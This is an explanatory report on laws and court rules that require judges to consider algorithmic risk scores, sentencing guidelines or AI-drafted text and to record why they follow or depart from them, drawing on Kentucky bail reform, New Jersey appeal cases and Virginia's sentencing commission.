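# Rules that require judges to consider AI recommendations and record their reliance on them

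## What these rules ask of a judge, and why they are made

Courts in several countries give judges software that estimates risk, proposes a decision or drafts text. Legislatures and courts have written rules about what the judge must do with the output. Some rules require the judge to look at it before deciding. Others require the judge to record whether the decision followed it, or to give reasons if it did not. The rules generally leave the decision to the judge. Many of the tools used in bail and sentencing are short checklists with fixed weights, far simpler than current AI, but courts now face the same questions about text from large language models.

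### Five duties in one phone call

Kentucky's bail procedure in the early 2010s, described in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), is a clear example of such a rule. After the police booked someone into jail, a pretrial services officer (an administrative court employee) interviewed the person and completed a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge, outlined the case and passed on the result, for instance "moderate risk, release without money bail". The judge decided in a few minutes. A judge who wanted to require money bail against the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

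The obligation in the Kentucky Revised Statutes is that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment". A legislature could ask for more than that, or less. Five different duties could attach to the same call:

1. Consult the tool: the judge hears the risk level and the recommendation before deciding.
2. Weigh its output: the judge gives "moderate risk" some place among the other facts, such as a weak prosecution case or a steady job.
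3. Record what it reported: the file shows the level and the recommendation, whatever the judge then did.
4. Explain the decision: the judge states why release, or money bail, was right for this defendant.
5. Submit the record to review: an appeal court, an administrator or an outside researcher can read the file and question it.

A "duty to consider" like Kentucky's covers the first two duties, consulting the recommendation and weighing it. An outsider can verify consulting by checking whether the officer read out the risk level. Weighing happens in the judge's head, and only the later duties leave any trace of it.

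A New Jersey case shows how a judge can meet some of these duties and miss others. The state's bail statute also provides that the court "shall consider" the risk assessment and the recommendation. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court read those words to mean that a judge may not ignore the recommendation but need not follow it. The defendant, a twenty-year-old man, was charged with attempting to sexually assault a child. The tool scored him one out of six for the risk of missing court and two out of six for the risk of a new crime, but the pretrial service recommended against release. The trial judge released him on conditions. When the appeal judges ordered a written statement of reasons, the trial judge supplied one within days that cited the low scores but left out the recommendation. The judge had consulted the tool and recorded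 some reasons, but nobody reading the file could tell why he or she had rejected the advice to detain. The appeal judges sent the case back, partly for that reason.

### Predictions, recommendations and drafts

The same process produced both C.W.'s low scores and the advice to detain him. This is possible because the scores only predict what a defendant will do, and somebody has to choose which action to recommend for each prediction. Albright calls this choice a "normative mapping" and says that many different recommendations fit the same predictions. Kentucky's checklist ran from 0 to 24 points, and the state recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. If the state had set the cutoff at 2, it would have pushed judges towards requiring money far more often, with the same checklist and the same accuracy.

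In New Jersey the gap between the two can be wider still, because the recommendation depends on more than the score. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) describes two components. The first measures risk from nine factors, such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The second is a decision framework for managing that risk, and it depends mainly on the current charge. For certain charges, including first-degree robbery and carjacking, it recommends against release whatever the score. Hassan Travis, whose appeal the court heard together with Mercedes's, had no criminal record and the lowest possible score on both scales, but the framework recommended that he stay in jail because he was charged with first-degree robbery. A legislature can also set the recommendation itself. A directive from New Jersey Courts (2022) reports that a new statute requires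 the pretrial service to recommend no release for specific firearms charges.

A judge may disagree with a recommendation for several different reasons, which the framework in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) helps to sort. The tool bases its prediction on recorded facts (X). The judge's separate prediction depends on X, on things the tool has no data on (U; the paper's examples are remorse and a gang tattoo), and on noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. In making the decision (D), the judge may also weigh aims unrelated to prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore know something in U, have reacted to noise, think the cut-off too strict, or care about deterrence. If the file gives only "flight risk" as the reason, a reader can hardly tell which of these applied.

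A generated draft is another kind of output, in which a language model writes some or all of an order, a summary of the evidence or a passage of legal reasoning, and the judge edits and signs it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports the position of the New York courts' advisory committee on AI, which is that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. That limit is hard to enforce. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, which a reader can check against a legal database, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Nothing in the draft shows that something is missing, so a reader can find an omission only by redoing the work. Rules designed for bail scores are also hard to apply to drafts, because a draft has no single proposal to accept or refuse. If a judge rewrites two paragraphs out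 of ten, it is unclear whether that counts as a departure.

### Two kinds of record

Recording rules differ mainly in what they require when the judge agrees with the tool. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), a court that makes an order "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must explain why in the document that authorizes release. The provision does not require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation, so the record it creates is a departure-only record. A reliance record is kept by the judge in every case and shows what the tool reported and what part it played in the decision.

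Suppose a judge hears a hundred bail cases and follows the AI recommendation in ninety. If judges must explain only their departures, the record will contain ten explanations. It won't show whether the judge worked through the other ninety files and happened to agree, or stopped reading them at some point. Because only departures require extra writing, a tired judge with a long list of cases also always has a small incentive to agree.

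The reliance record takes more of everyone's time, and its entries can turn into boilerplate, but it provides a complete series of decisions, including those in which the judge agreed with the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss recording decisions as a way to build a track record in which a biased pattern may show, and add that a single decision cannot establish bias. Excessive agreement would be hard to detect in a series that left out the agreements.

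### What lawmakers and courts hope to achieve

The oldest aim is consistency, which means that two defendants with the same history and charge should get much the same treatment from different judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) starts from this expectation and argues for making judges' own decision rules explicit, so that others can hold judges to account for them. China's searches for similar cases and its alerts about unusual judgments serve the same aim.

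A second aim is to get judges to use an accurate tool. A state that has paid for a good predictor gains nothing from it if judges routinely disregard its advice, a possibility that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi raise. States often want the tool used so that fewer people are jailed. Kentucky passed its law after the number of people behind bars had grown for a decade, and New Jersey's statute directs courts to rely primarily on release without money bail. Garrett and Monahan argue in *Judging Risk*, a California Law Review article, that risk assessment will not succeed in addressing mass incarceration unless lawmakers and judges regulate how judges use it.

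Written reasons also help an appeal court review a judge's decision. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without writing down why. The New Jersey Supreme Court issued a short order sending the case back for a written explanation, without a full opinion on whether release was right.

The same paper trail can expose a tool's faults as well as a judge's, as New Jersey's early cases show. C.W.'s scores took no account of his juvenile record, which included an adjudication for attempted sexual assault and three years of confinement. The form given to the judge said "Release Not Recommended" but then listed conditions "If Released", and the Appellate Division suspected that the trial judge had treated these as equal options. Court administrators had by then removed the "If Released" wording. In Mercedes's case, the tool had counted an earlier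 shooting charge as "pending" when he was arrested for drugs, which raised his scores. The trial judge checked the basis for the scores and disregarded that factor, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the charge did not meet the definition of "pending". The written reasons also let the court identify faults in the judge's own analysis, including the slight weight given to nine missed court dates.

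Finally, some rules are meant to keep the decision with the judge. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts start from the principle that judicial power belongs only to the courts, and they guarantee access to a human judge.

### Where the aims collide

These aims are in tension. A lawmaker who wants judges to use the tool will favor requiring a record only when they depart from its recommendation, because the extra work of disagreeing nudges them towards following it. A lawmaker who wants independent judgment should dislike that effect, and might require reasons either way or have judges note their own view before they see the output. If judges follow the tool in 95% of cases, the first lawmaker can report that the rule is working, but the second has reason to investigate.

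New Jersey faced a conflict of this kind within about a year. Its bail statute presumed that defendants should go free before trial, except those facing murder charges or a possible life sentence. A majority of the committee that drafted the accompanying court rules wanted more exceptions, to avoid lengthy hearings. The committee could not rewrite the statute, so it proposed a rule under which a recommendation against release could be sufficient evidence for detention. But the decision framework automatically produced that recommendation for a list of charges. Under the rule and the framework together, a robbery charge could keep someone in jail with no further proof of risk, which the statute did not allow. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court rewrote the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, unless the charge is one of the statutory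 exceptions. The court amended the rule again in 2022, after the legislature's change on firearms charges.

The worry behind rules that protect independence is automation bias. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, describes this as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. A judge shows it, for example, by accepting a "moderate risk" rating without asking whether the criminal record behind it is complete. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the definition workable for lawyers but too simple as science, since tiredness, workload, training and screen design all affect the bias.

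Anchoring is the pull that a number or proposal seen first exerts on a later judgment. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for American judges, Dixon and colleagues (2025) warn against becoming "anchored" to an AI's response and treat this as another name for automation bias. The two overlap, but the difference matters when writing a rule. A judge can check every fact in a file, find no error, and still settle on a sentence closer to the proposed figure than they would have chosen unprompted. More checking helps against automation bias, but changing the order in which the judge sees the material is probably a better remedy for anchoring.

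Warnings can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people on guard against over-reliance may start to discount good advice, which may harm the person whose case it is. A more sensible goal is what Williams, drawing on research into how people work with machines, calls appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In principle, one can measure how often people do each. This is harder in bail cases, because a person in jail cannot skip court or commit a new offense outside, so nobody finds out whether the detention was a mistake. A recommendation is also partly a policy choice, so there may be no right answer to measure it against.

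### Three senses of responsibility

Nearly every rule of this kind states that the judge remains responsible, which covers three things. First, the judge can actually decide otherwise, which Article 14 describes as the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. Second, the judge can give reasons for the decision that hold up without citing the tool. Third, if the decision turns out badly, the judge answers for it to an appeal court, a disciplinary body or the voters.

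A judge can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Kentucky's judges had full control, since they could depart from a recommendation by saying two words on the phone, but those words explained little. Consequences are the least settled of the three. Dixon and colleagues hold judicial officers responsible for anything produced in their name, which makes the formal duty clear, but blame does not necessarily follow it. Albright argues that when a judge follows a recommendation and the released person commits a crime, some of the blame passes to whoever designed the recommendation, which in Kentucky was the legislature. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes more of the blame. Albright's example is a prosecutor, the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a person freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls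 came partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment. If Albright is right, a recommendation to release makes release safer for the judge's career by shifting some responsibility for the consequences to someone else. That is useful to a state that wants fewer people in jail.

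## Kentucky: judges must consider a risk score before setting bail

### What the statute requires

One sentence of section 431.066 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS 431.066) requires judges to consider a risk assessment. In FindLaw's text, current to January 2025, a court deciding on bail must ask whether the defendant is a flight risk, is unlikely to appear for trial or is likely to endanger the public. In answering, it "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with factors listed in another section. The duty covers "verified and eligible" defendants, meaning people whom a pretrial officer can interview and assess and whose identity the officer can confirm.

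The next two subsections also require judges to act on the risk level. If a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on the person's own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond (a promise to pay if they don't). If the risk is moderate, the court must release the defendant on the same terms but must also consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

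The judge decides who poses a low risk after considering the score together with the other factors, and the requirement to release depends on that finding. A judge who is told that a defendant is a "moderate risk" can still find that the defendant is likely to flee, and then the requirement no longer applies. That is probably why Albright treats these subsections as recommendations, although their wording is mandatory and seems to leave the judge no choice about most defendants.

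The section requires a court to give reasons in a written order only when it refuses to release a defendant on credit for time spent in jail. Most defendants who can't pay their bail earn $100 towards it for each day in jail, so a person held on $500 goes free after five days. The credit excludes people convicted of certain violent or sexual offenses, and anyone the court finds to be a flight risk or a danger. The section doesn't require written reasons from a judge who demands money from someone with a low risk score.

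These provisions go back to House Bill 463, a law of about 150 pages that took effect on June 8, 2011. The sentence about the risk assessment seems to have been added slightly later. Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) reproduces the section as it stood that year, and it has no such sentence between the three kinds of risk and the rule for low-risk defendants. A later version, Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, includes it. However, Albright dates the duty from June 2011, when the risk level became a compulsory part of the conversation with the judge, so the duty may first have come from another part of the bill.

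Under a separate provision, reproduced in FindLaw's *Judicial guidelines for pretrial release of moderate-risk or high-risk defendants*, Kentucky's Supreme Court recommends guidelines for supervising such defendants, and judges "shall consider" those as well. The court also issued an order stating that judges' discretion was not limited.

### From twelve answers to a phone call

Kentucky Pretrial Services built the checklist itself by fitting a statistical model to the state's court records. It had twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, far more than any other factor. A past conviction for felony escape added 3. Prior misdemeanor convictions, a missed court date, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no verified local address added 2 each. A serious current felony charge added only 1.

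A defendant with a pending case, an old misdemeanor conviction, one missed court date and no verified address would score 13, the top of the moderate band (6 to 13), so after June 2011 the law recommended release without money bail. If the same person had also once missed court over a criminal traffic violation, the score would have been 14, which is high risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

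The officer told the judge only the risk level, not these totals, so the judge could not tell a 6 from a 13. Kentucky has handled bail by phone since 1976 because people in parts of the state live far from a courthouse. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge yet. Albright listened to eight sample calls that the state had put online. In them, the officer gave the person's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident from the police report.

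The 2011 law changed the call in two ways. Officers now had to include the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out, and a low or moderate level came with a recommendation. Judges could depart from that recommendation by giving only the words "flight risk" as a reason, which repeats one of the statute's own tests without adding a fact about the defendant.

The administrative data record the risk level and the bail decision in each case, but not what the officer and the judge discussed. Researchers therefore cannot directly check whether the judge heard the risk level before deciding on bail.

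Judges would have had to change their behavior substantially to follow the recommendation. About 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate bands, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing.

### Judges moved, then drifted back

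The first study of the change was *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who used about one million Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016. The Intercept (2020) reports her estimate that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. Albright's figures imply that even then, judges departed from the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

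More than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, had also noticed judges overriding the tool.

The duty to consider stayed in force throughout this period, so it cannot have been enough to make the change last. Kentucky did replace its checklist in July 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which complicates the comparison because judges in 2016 were hearing results from a different tool. Still, a judge who found in 2011 that two words were enough to depart had little reason to stop departing later. Judges' individual habits also mattered. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) says judges vary widely in how readily they release low-risk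 defendants.

The reform required judges to consider the risk level, attached a recommendation to it, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that recommendation. All three changes took effect on the same day, and Stevenson measured their combined effect, so her figures cannot show which of them influenced judges' decisions. Albright tries to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the other two changes.

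### The price of a visible mistake

Albright starts with a model in which judges risk more harm to their reputations by releasing someone without money bail than by setting it. If a defendant released without money bail is rearrested or misses court, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have gone well. If the defendant pays, gets out and then commits an offense, the judge's strictness looks justified, so Albright assumes that this outcome does no harm to the judge's reputation.

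Four quantities remain. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will commit misconduct, and *M* the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge sets money bail when

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that money bail leads to detention half the time and that detaining someone is a loss of 10 units to the judge. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. If a released defendant commits misconduct, the mistake is visible and the loss is 40 units. Releasing a defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. Since 8 is more than 5, the judge sets money bail.

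Now suppose the legislature recommends release for this defendant, and sharing the blame halves the penalty for a mistake to 20 units. The expected penalty for release is now 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than 5, so the judge releases the defendant despite knowing that the risk hasn't changed.

| Chance of misconduct | Cost of release, no recommendation | Decision | Cost of release, with recommendation | Decision |
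|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | Release | 2 | Release |
| 20% | 8 | Money bail | 4 | Release |
| 30% | 12 | Money bail | 6 | Money bail |

With these numbers, the recommendation raises the chance of misconduct at which the judge sets money bail from 12.5% to 25%. Defendants between the two thresholds go free because of the recommendation. Those below 12.5% would have gone free anyway. Those above 25% still face money bail, which fits the many departures that remained after 2011.

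Albright offers some anecdotal support, citing a news report that judges in New York routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

The model's prediction differs from that of the usual view, which is that these tools work by informing judges. Kentucky judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and that level alone determined the recommendation. If only information mattered, adding the recommendation should have changed nothing. If the recommendation reduced the consequences judges face for mistakes, release rates should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed flat for high-risk ones.

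### Separating the recommendation from the duty

To test this, Albright used first bail decisions by district judges between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013, when the checklist and its weights did not change. The paper describes a dataset of about 131,000 cases, though its main regression table lists 142,466. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, which would have changed the mix of people reaching the judge, so Albright dropped those offenses from the whole period.

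The first design is a difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in two groups. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so the change in their release rate serves as an estimate of what would have happened without one. Compared with them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a starting rate of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points at a score of 0, where the starting rate was 60%, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, where the starting rate was 18%.

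The second design, called a difference-in-discontinuities, compares people scoring 13 and 14, on either side of the cut-off. Their risk is nearly the same, but only those scoring 13 got the recommendation. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of that gap had other causes, because a 13 was also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and people just over the line more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was already 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, a relative increase of about 40% on a base of 16% for people scoring 14.

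Neither design fully isolates the effect of the recommendation, because the duty to consider risk levels began on the same day. If some judges had never heard the levels before June 2011 and then had to, part of the measured effect would come from hearing them. Albright therefore needed to know how often judges had used the levels before they were required to, but the data did not record this.

At the checklist's other boundary, between scores of 5 and 6, the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump in judges' decisions must come from the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, when judges had to hear the label. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally in both periods, they must have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).

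Albright then estimated how much of the 6.2 points at the upper cut-off the remaining 20% of cases could explain. The label "moderate" in place of "high" could account for at most 8.1 points there, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 30–40% for marginal cases.

As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero. A judge can see without a tool that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk, so hearing the label should add almost no information. The rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

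Kentucky's judges already looked at the risk level in about 80% of cases, so a duty to consider it could change what they knew in only about a fifth. At the cut-off, the duty accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, or about a quarter, and possibly none. A legislature that wants different decisions therefore gets more from stating what it recommends than from requiring judges to consider a score. But a recommendation will change decisions even where it tells the judge nothing new, so a legislature should be wary of adding one if it only wants judges to be better informed and otherwise free.

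The 80% is a rough estimate. It rests on less than three months of data from before the law, and the 2-point gap behind it is not statistically significant, so the true share could be close to 100% or a good deal lower than 80%. The estimate also assumes that judges consulted the levels equally often at both boundaries. Kentucky had used risk tools for years, so a duty to consider a score might have a much larger effect in places where judges have never seen one.

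The explanation in terms of blame is also open to doubt. The results suggest that recommendations do more than convey information, but they don't show that concern for reputation is the reason. Low- and moderate-risk defendants were also the only ones for whom judges now had to give a reason before setting money bail, and the only ones covered by the words "shall order". Some judges may have been obeying the legislature, or may have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to explain a departure from it. Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect includes any such effects, and Albright describes the results only as "consistent with" lower liability. The data also end in mid-2013, so they can't show whether the effect lasted through the decline that Stevenson found.

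Two other studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations influence decisions. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its detention tool, release rates fell by half, although the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time. Earlier work on sentencing guidelines used arithmetic errors on the worksheets and found that sentences moved towards the recommendation even when it was wrong by accident.

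### New Jersey requires the reason in writing

New Jersey's rule on departures, N.J.S.A. 2A:162-23, requires a written explanation, whereas Kentucky accepted a few words on the phone. Kentucky's law never recommended detention, so judges there needed a reason only for being stricter than the recommendation. New Jersey judges must also explain a decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

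Albright's model has no term for the effort of explaining a decision, but one is easy to add. In the example above, setting money bail meant a loss of 5 units for the judge. If departing from a recommendation to release also requires writing a paragraph, and writing it adds 1 unit, the loss becomes 6. The tipping point then rises from a 25% chance of misconduct to 30%, and the judge is indifferent between release and money bail for the defendant in the bottom row of the table. When the tool recommends detention, the same paragraph adds to the judge's loss from release. A written-reasons rule therefore gives judges more reason to follow whatever the tool recommends, including New Jersey's automatic advice to detain on certain charges.

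In return, courts can enforce the rule. In *C.W.* and *Baker*, the appeal courts sent cases back because the trial judge had not explained the departure. An appeal court has much less to examine when a Kentucky judge just says "flight risk" aloud. But those cases were appealed, so they don't show how many ordinary release orders in New Jersey contain the explanation, or how many of the explanations are more than a stock phrase.

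### Bills to replace the duty

Kentucky legislators have tried several times to change the system. In 2019 Representative John Blanton proposed House Bill 94 to stop judges from imposing financial conditions on defendants awaiting trial. Judges objected. According to The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges*, Judge Julie Reinhardt Ward testified that judges want discretion not "for our egos" but because they have obligations to voters and the community. This resembles the motive in Albright's model, since a judge who answers to voters has reason to fear a visible mistake. Three years later Senator Brandon Storm tried a different approach with Senate Bill 31. WEKU (2022), a public radio station, describes the bill as giving people a right to a release hearing if a court had refused them release or they could not afford bail.

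The most thorough proposal was House Bill 327, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2026). It would have deleted the sentence that requires courts to consider the risk assessment, but it would also have given the tool more influence over the court's decision. Under the current section, the judge decides whether a defendant poses a low or moderate risk. Under the bill, pretrial services would have set the risk level using a validated tool, and that level and the charge together would have determined what the court could do.

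| Charge | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most misdemeanors and lowest-level felonies | Pretrial officer releases | Pretrial officer releases | Court must release |
| More serious felony, not on a special list | Court must release | Court must release | Court may release or hold for a hearing |
| More serious felony on the "enhanced scrutiny" list | Court must release | Court may release or hold for a hearing | Court must hold for a hearing |
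| Violent or sexual offense | Court may release or hold for a hearing | Court must hold for a hearing | Court must hold for a hearing |

The judge would have chosen between release and detention at the first decision in only three of the twelve boxes, though in several others the court could have added conditions such as supervision. Cases in the first two boxes would normally not have reached a judge. An officer could refer one to the court only if the defendant had been convicted of a violent or sexual offense in the past five years and a supervisor approved.

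The judge would have made their own assessment later, at a detention hearing within five days, where the defendant would have had a right to a lawyer. To keep someone in jail, the court would have needed clear and convincing evidence that no set of conditions could reasonably ensure public safety and the person's return to court. It would also have had to make written findings of fact and state its reasons. The bill listed factors for the judge to weigh, including family ties, employment, criminal history and the danger to others, but not the risk level. The risk level would still have affected money bail, which the court could have imposed only on high-risk defendants who might miss court, posed no danger to the public and faced no violent or sexual charge.

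Unlike New Jersey's rule, the bill would have required written reasons whenever the court detained a defendant, whether or not it disagreed with the tool. A judge would have had to justify detaining a high-risk defendant as fully as a low-risk one, so agreeing with the tool would have saved no work at the hearing. The reasons would also have had to concern the individual defendant, because the court could not have met the standard of proof by citing a score. But the bill would have left far more of the first decision to the tool than Kentucky does now. Its drafters seem to have anticipated some of the risk, since they required regular checks that the tool predicted accurately across racial groups, ethnic groups and genders.

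The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 327* (2026) stalled in the House Judiciary Committee, where it was referred on January 20. The legislature's page for the bill lists no later action, and Latek (2026) reports in *190 new laws in Kentucky taking effect this Wednesday* that lawmakers adjourned on April 15. A similar bill from the same three sponsors, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), had stopped at the same committee. The index of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Revised Statutes* still lists KRS 431.066 under a title that includes the credit for time in jail, which House Bill 327 would have abolished. Kentucky's judges therefore still have to consider the risk assessment, and the section still does not require them to record what they concluded from it.

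## Virginia: written reasons for departing from sentencing recommendations

Virginia requires far more paperwork from its judges than Kentucky does. In nearly every felony case, the judge receives a recommended sentence, must state in court that he or she has considered it, and must explain in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. For some nonviolent offenders, a risk score can add a second recommendation, to use an alternative to prison or jail. Judges do not have to explain a decision to reject this second recommendation.

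### How the guidelines produce a range

Virginia abolished discretionary parole effective January 1, 1995, and set up a commission within the judicial branch to recommend sentences. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the recommendations are based on the sentences judges have given, so that each one represents a typical case. Violent offenders are the main exception, because the legislature wanted them to serve up to six times as long as before.

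A probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets that award points for the offense and the defendant's record. On the first of the larceny worksheets that the commission proposed in 2025, a score of 19 or more leads to a recommendation of incarceration, and a lower score leads to a recommendation of probation. The second sets the recommended range for the length of incarceration, and each point adds a month to the midpoint. The range extends above and below the midpoint by one standard deviation of past sentences at that score (a measure of how widely they varied). In the commission's illustration, sentences at a score of 10 have a standard deviation of 4 months, so the range would run from 6 to 14 months before some smoothing.

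The Code of Virginia's *Sentencing guidelines modifications; effective date* makes changes in an annual report effective the following July 1 unless the law provides otherwise, so these worksheets were due to take effect in July 2026.

### What section 19.2-298.01 requires

The Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* covers all felonies except the most serious class. Its main provisions are:

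- Review: the court must have the worksheets presented to it and "review and consider the suitability of the applicable discretionary sentencing guidelines".
- Statement: before imposing sentence, the court "shall state for the record" that it has done so. It must also put the completed worksheets in the case record, "open for inspection".
- Explanation: if the sentence is "either greater or less than that indicated" by the guidelines, the court must file "a written explanation of such departure".
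- Reporting: the clerk must send the commission the sentencing order, the worksheets and any explanation within five days.
- No appeal: failure to follow any of these provisions "shall not be reviewable on appeal" or support any other challenge to the conviction or sentence.

A judge can satisfy the second provision with one sentence that doesn't state how much weight the guidelines received. Judges must write an explanation only when they depart from the guidelines, although the worksheets record the recommendation in every case. New Jersey's appeal courts send a case back when the explanation is missing, but the last provision prevents Virginia's appeal courts from doing so.

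### Adding a risk score

When the legislature abolished parole, it also asked the commission to study whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail, so that judges could give them some other punishment. The commission had a tool by 1996, began piloting it in 1997, and extended it statewide in July 2002 to felony larceny, fraud and drug cases. About a decade later, it recommended splitting the tool into one version for drug offenders and another for larceny and fraud offenders.

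The tool applies only to people for whom the guidelines recommend incarceration. It excludes anyone who has a current or past violent felony conviction, faces a mandatory minimum term, or has been convicted of distributing an ounce or more of cocaine. If an eligible defendant scores below the cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative sanction, such as probation or drug treatment. If the score is higher, the ordinary range applies.

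The commission counts a judge as agreeing with the guidelines whether the judge accepts the alternative or imposes a term within the ordinary range. The statute requires an explanation only for a sentence outside what the guidelines indicate, so a judge can accept or reject the risk recommendation without recording a reason.

A third route opened in July 2021. If the judge finds that the defendant gave substantial assistance, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse, the bottom of the recommended range drops to zero if it was three years or less and is halved if it was higher. The judge only has to tick a box to record this finding. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2021 Supplement* (2021) confirms that the judge does not have to explain a sentence within the modified range as a departure.

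For a defendant with a range of 6 to 14 months, the rules work out as follows:

| Sentence | No alternative recommended | Alternative recommended | Judge ticks the 2021 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Written reason | No reason | No reason |
| 10 months | No reason | No reason | No reason |
| 18 months | Written reason | Written reason | Written reason |

When the score is low, a judge therefore doesn't have to explain choosing probation, but the score adds no work for a judge who chooses 10 months in jail instead. Kentucky's law, by contrast, required judges to explain refusing to release a low-risk defendant, though a couple of words were enough. A low score in Virginia has also mattered less since 2021, because a judge who wants to avoid incarceration can often tick the box whatever the score.

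Virginia has used a different tool for sex offenders since July 2001. Depending on the score, it raises the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so the judge can impose a longer sentence without having to explain it. Judges seldom use the extended part of the range. In the year to June 2025, they did so in 8 of the 72 sexual assault cases where the tool had raised the limit, and in none of the 61 rape cases.

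### Enforcement without appeals

With appeals ruled out, three weaker forms of pressure remain. The first is publicity. Anyone can in principle inspect the worksheets in a case file and see whether the judge explained a departure, but they have to check each file individually.

The second is the commission, whose staff check incoming worksheets, try to resolve errors and omissions, and publish rates of agreement for each of the state's 31 judicial circuits. Its *Sentencing Guidelines Data* page also offers yearly datasets. But the annual report groups judges by circuit, so a judge who never writes reasons can go unnoticed. The commission's strongest inducement may be that it reads the explanations when it revises the guidelines, so a judge who thinks a range is too harsh can help to change it by saying so.

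The third is reappointment. Virginia's legislature elects circuit judges for eight-year terms and decides whether to re-elect them, so legislators could in theory hold a poor compliance record against a judge, though they may care more about other things. Judges told Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, who interviewed them for a study of the risk tool, that they feared releasing someone who then reoffends, which is the same fear that Albright's model assumes. Concern about re-election therefore gives judges a reason to be strict, but little reason to fill in a form.

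The commission's figures suggest that these pressures are not enough. In its 2025 report, the commission says it could not discern a reason for 337 of 1,677 sentences below the range (20%) and 284 of 1,924 above it (15%). The report's tables show much higher rates. Added up across all offense groups, they list "No Departure Reason Given" for 767 of 1,693 downward departures (45%). For upward departures, excluding sexual offenses, the total is 389 of 1,470 (26%).

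The tables are probably more accurate. Elsewhere the report gives 1,612 upward departures for the year, not the 1,924 in the first set of figures, so that passage may use numbers from an earlier year. Some explanations may also have been in court files but never reached the commission. Still, thirty years after the duty began, one downward departure in five has no usable reason, even on the lower figure.

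Judges seem to take more care to record their reasons when the stakes are higher. The reason was missing in 13% of upward departures in homicide cases, but 47% of downward departures in cases involving the main class of illegal drugs.

### What judges write, and how often they agree

The most common reason judges give for departing in either direction is a plea agreement or joint recommendation. They cite one in 493 of the 1,693 downward departures, compared with 117 that cite an alternative, treatment or similar sentence. Other common reasons for going lower include problems with evidence or witnesses and the defendant's progress in rehabilitation. Judges who go higher often cite the facts of the offense and the defendant's criminal record.

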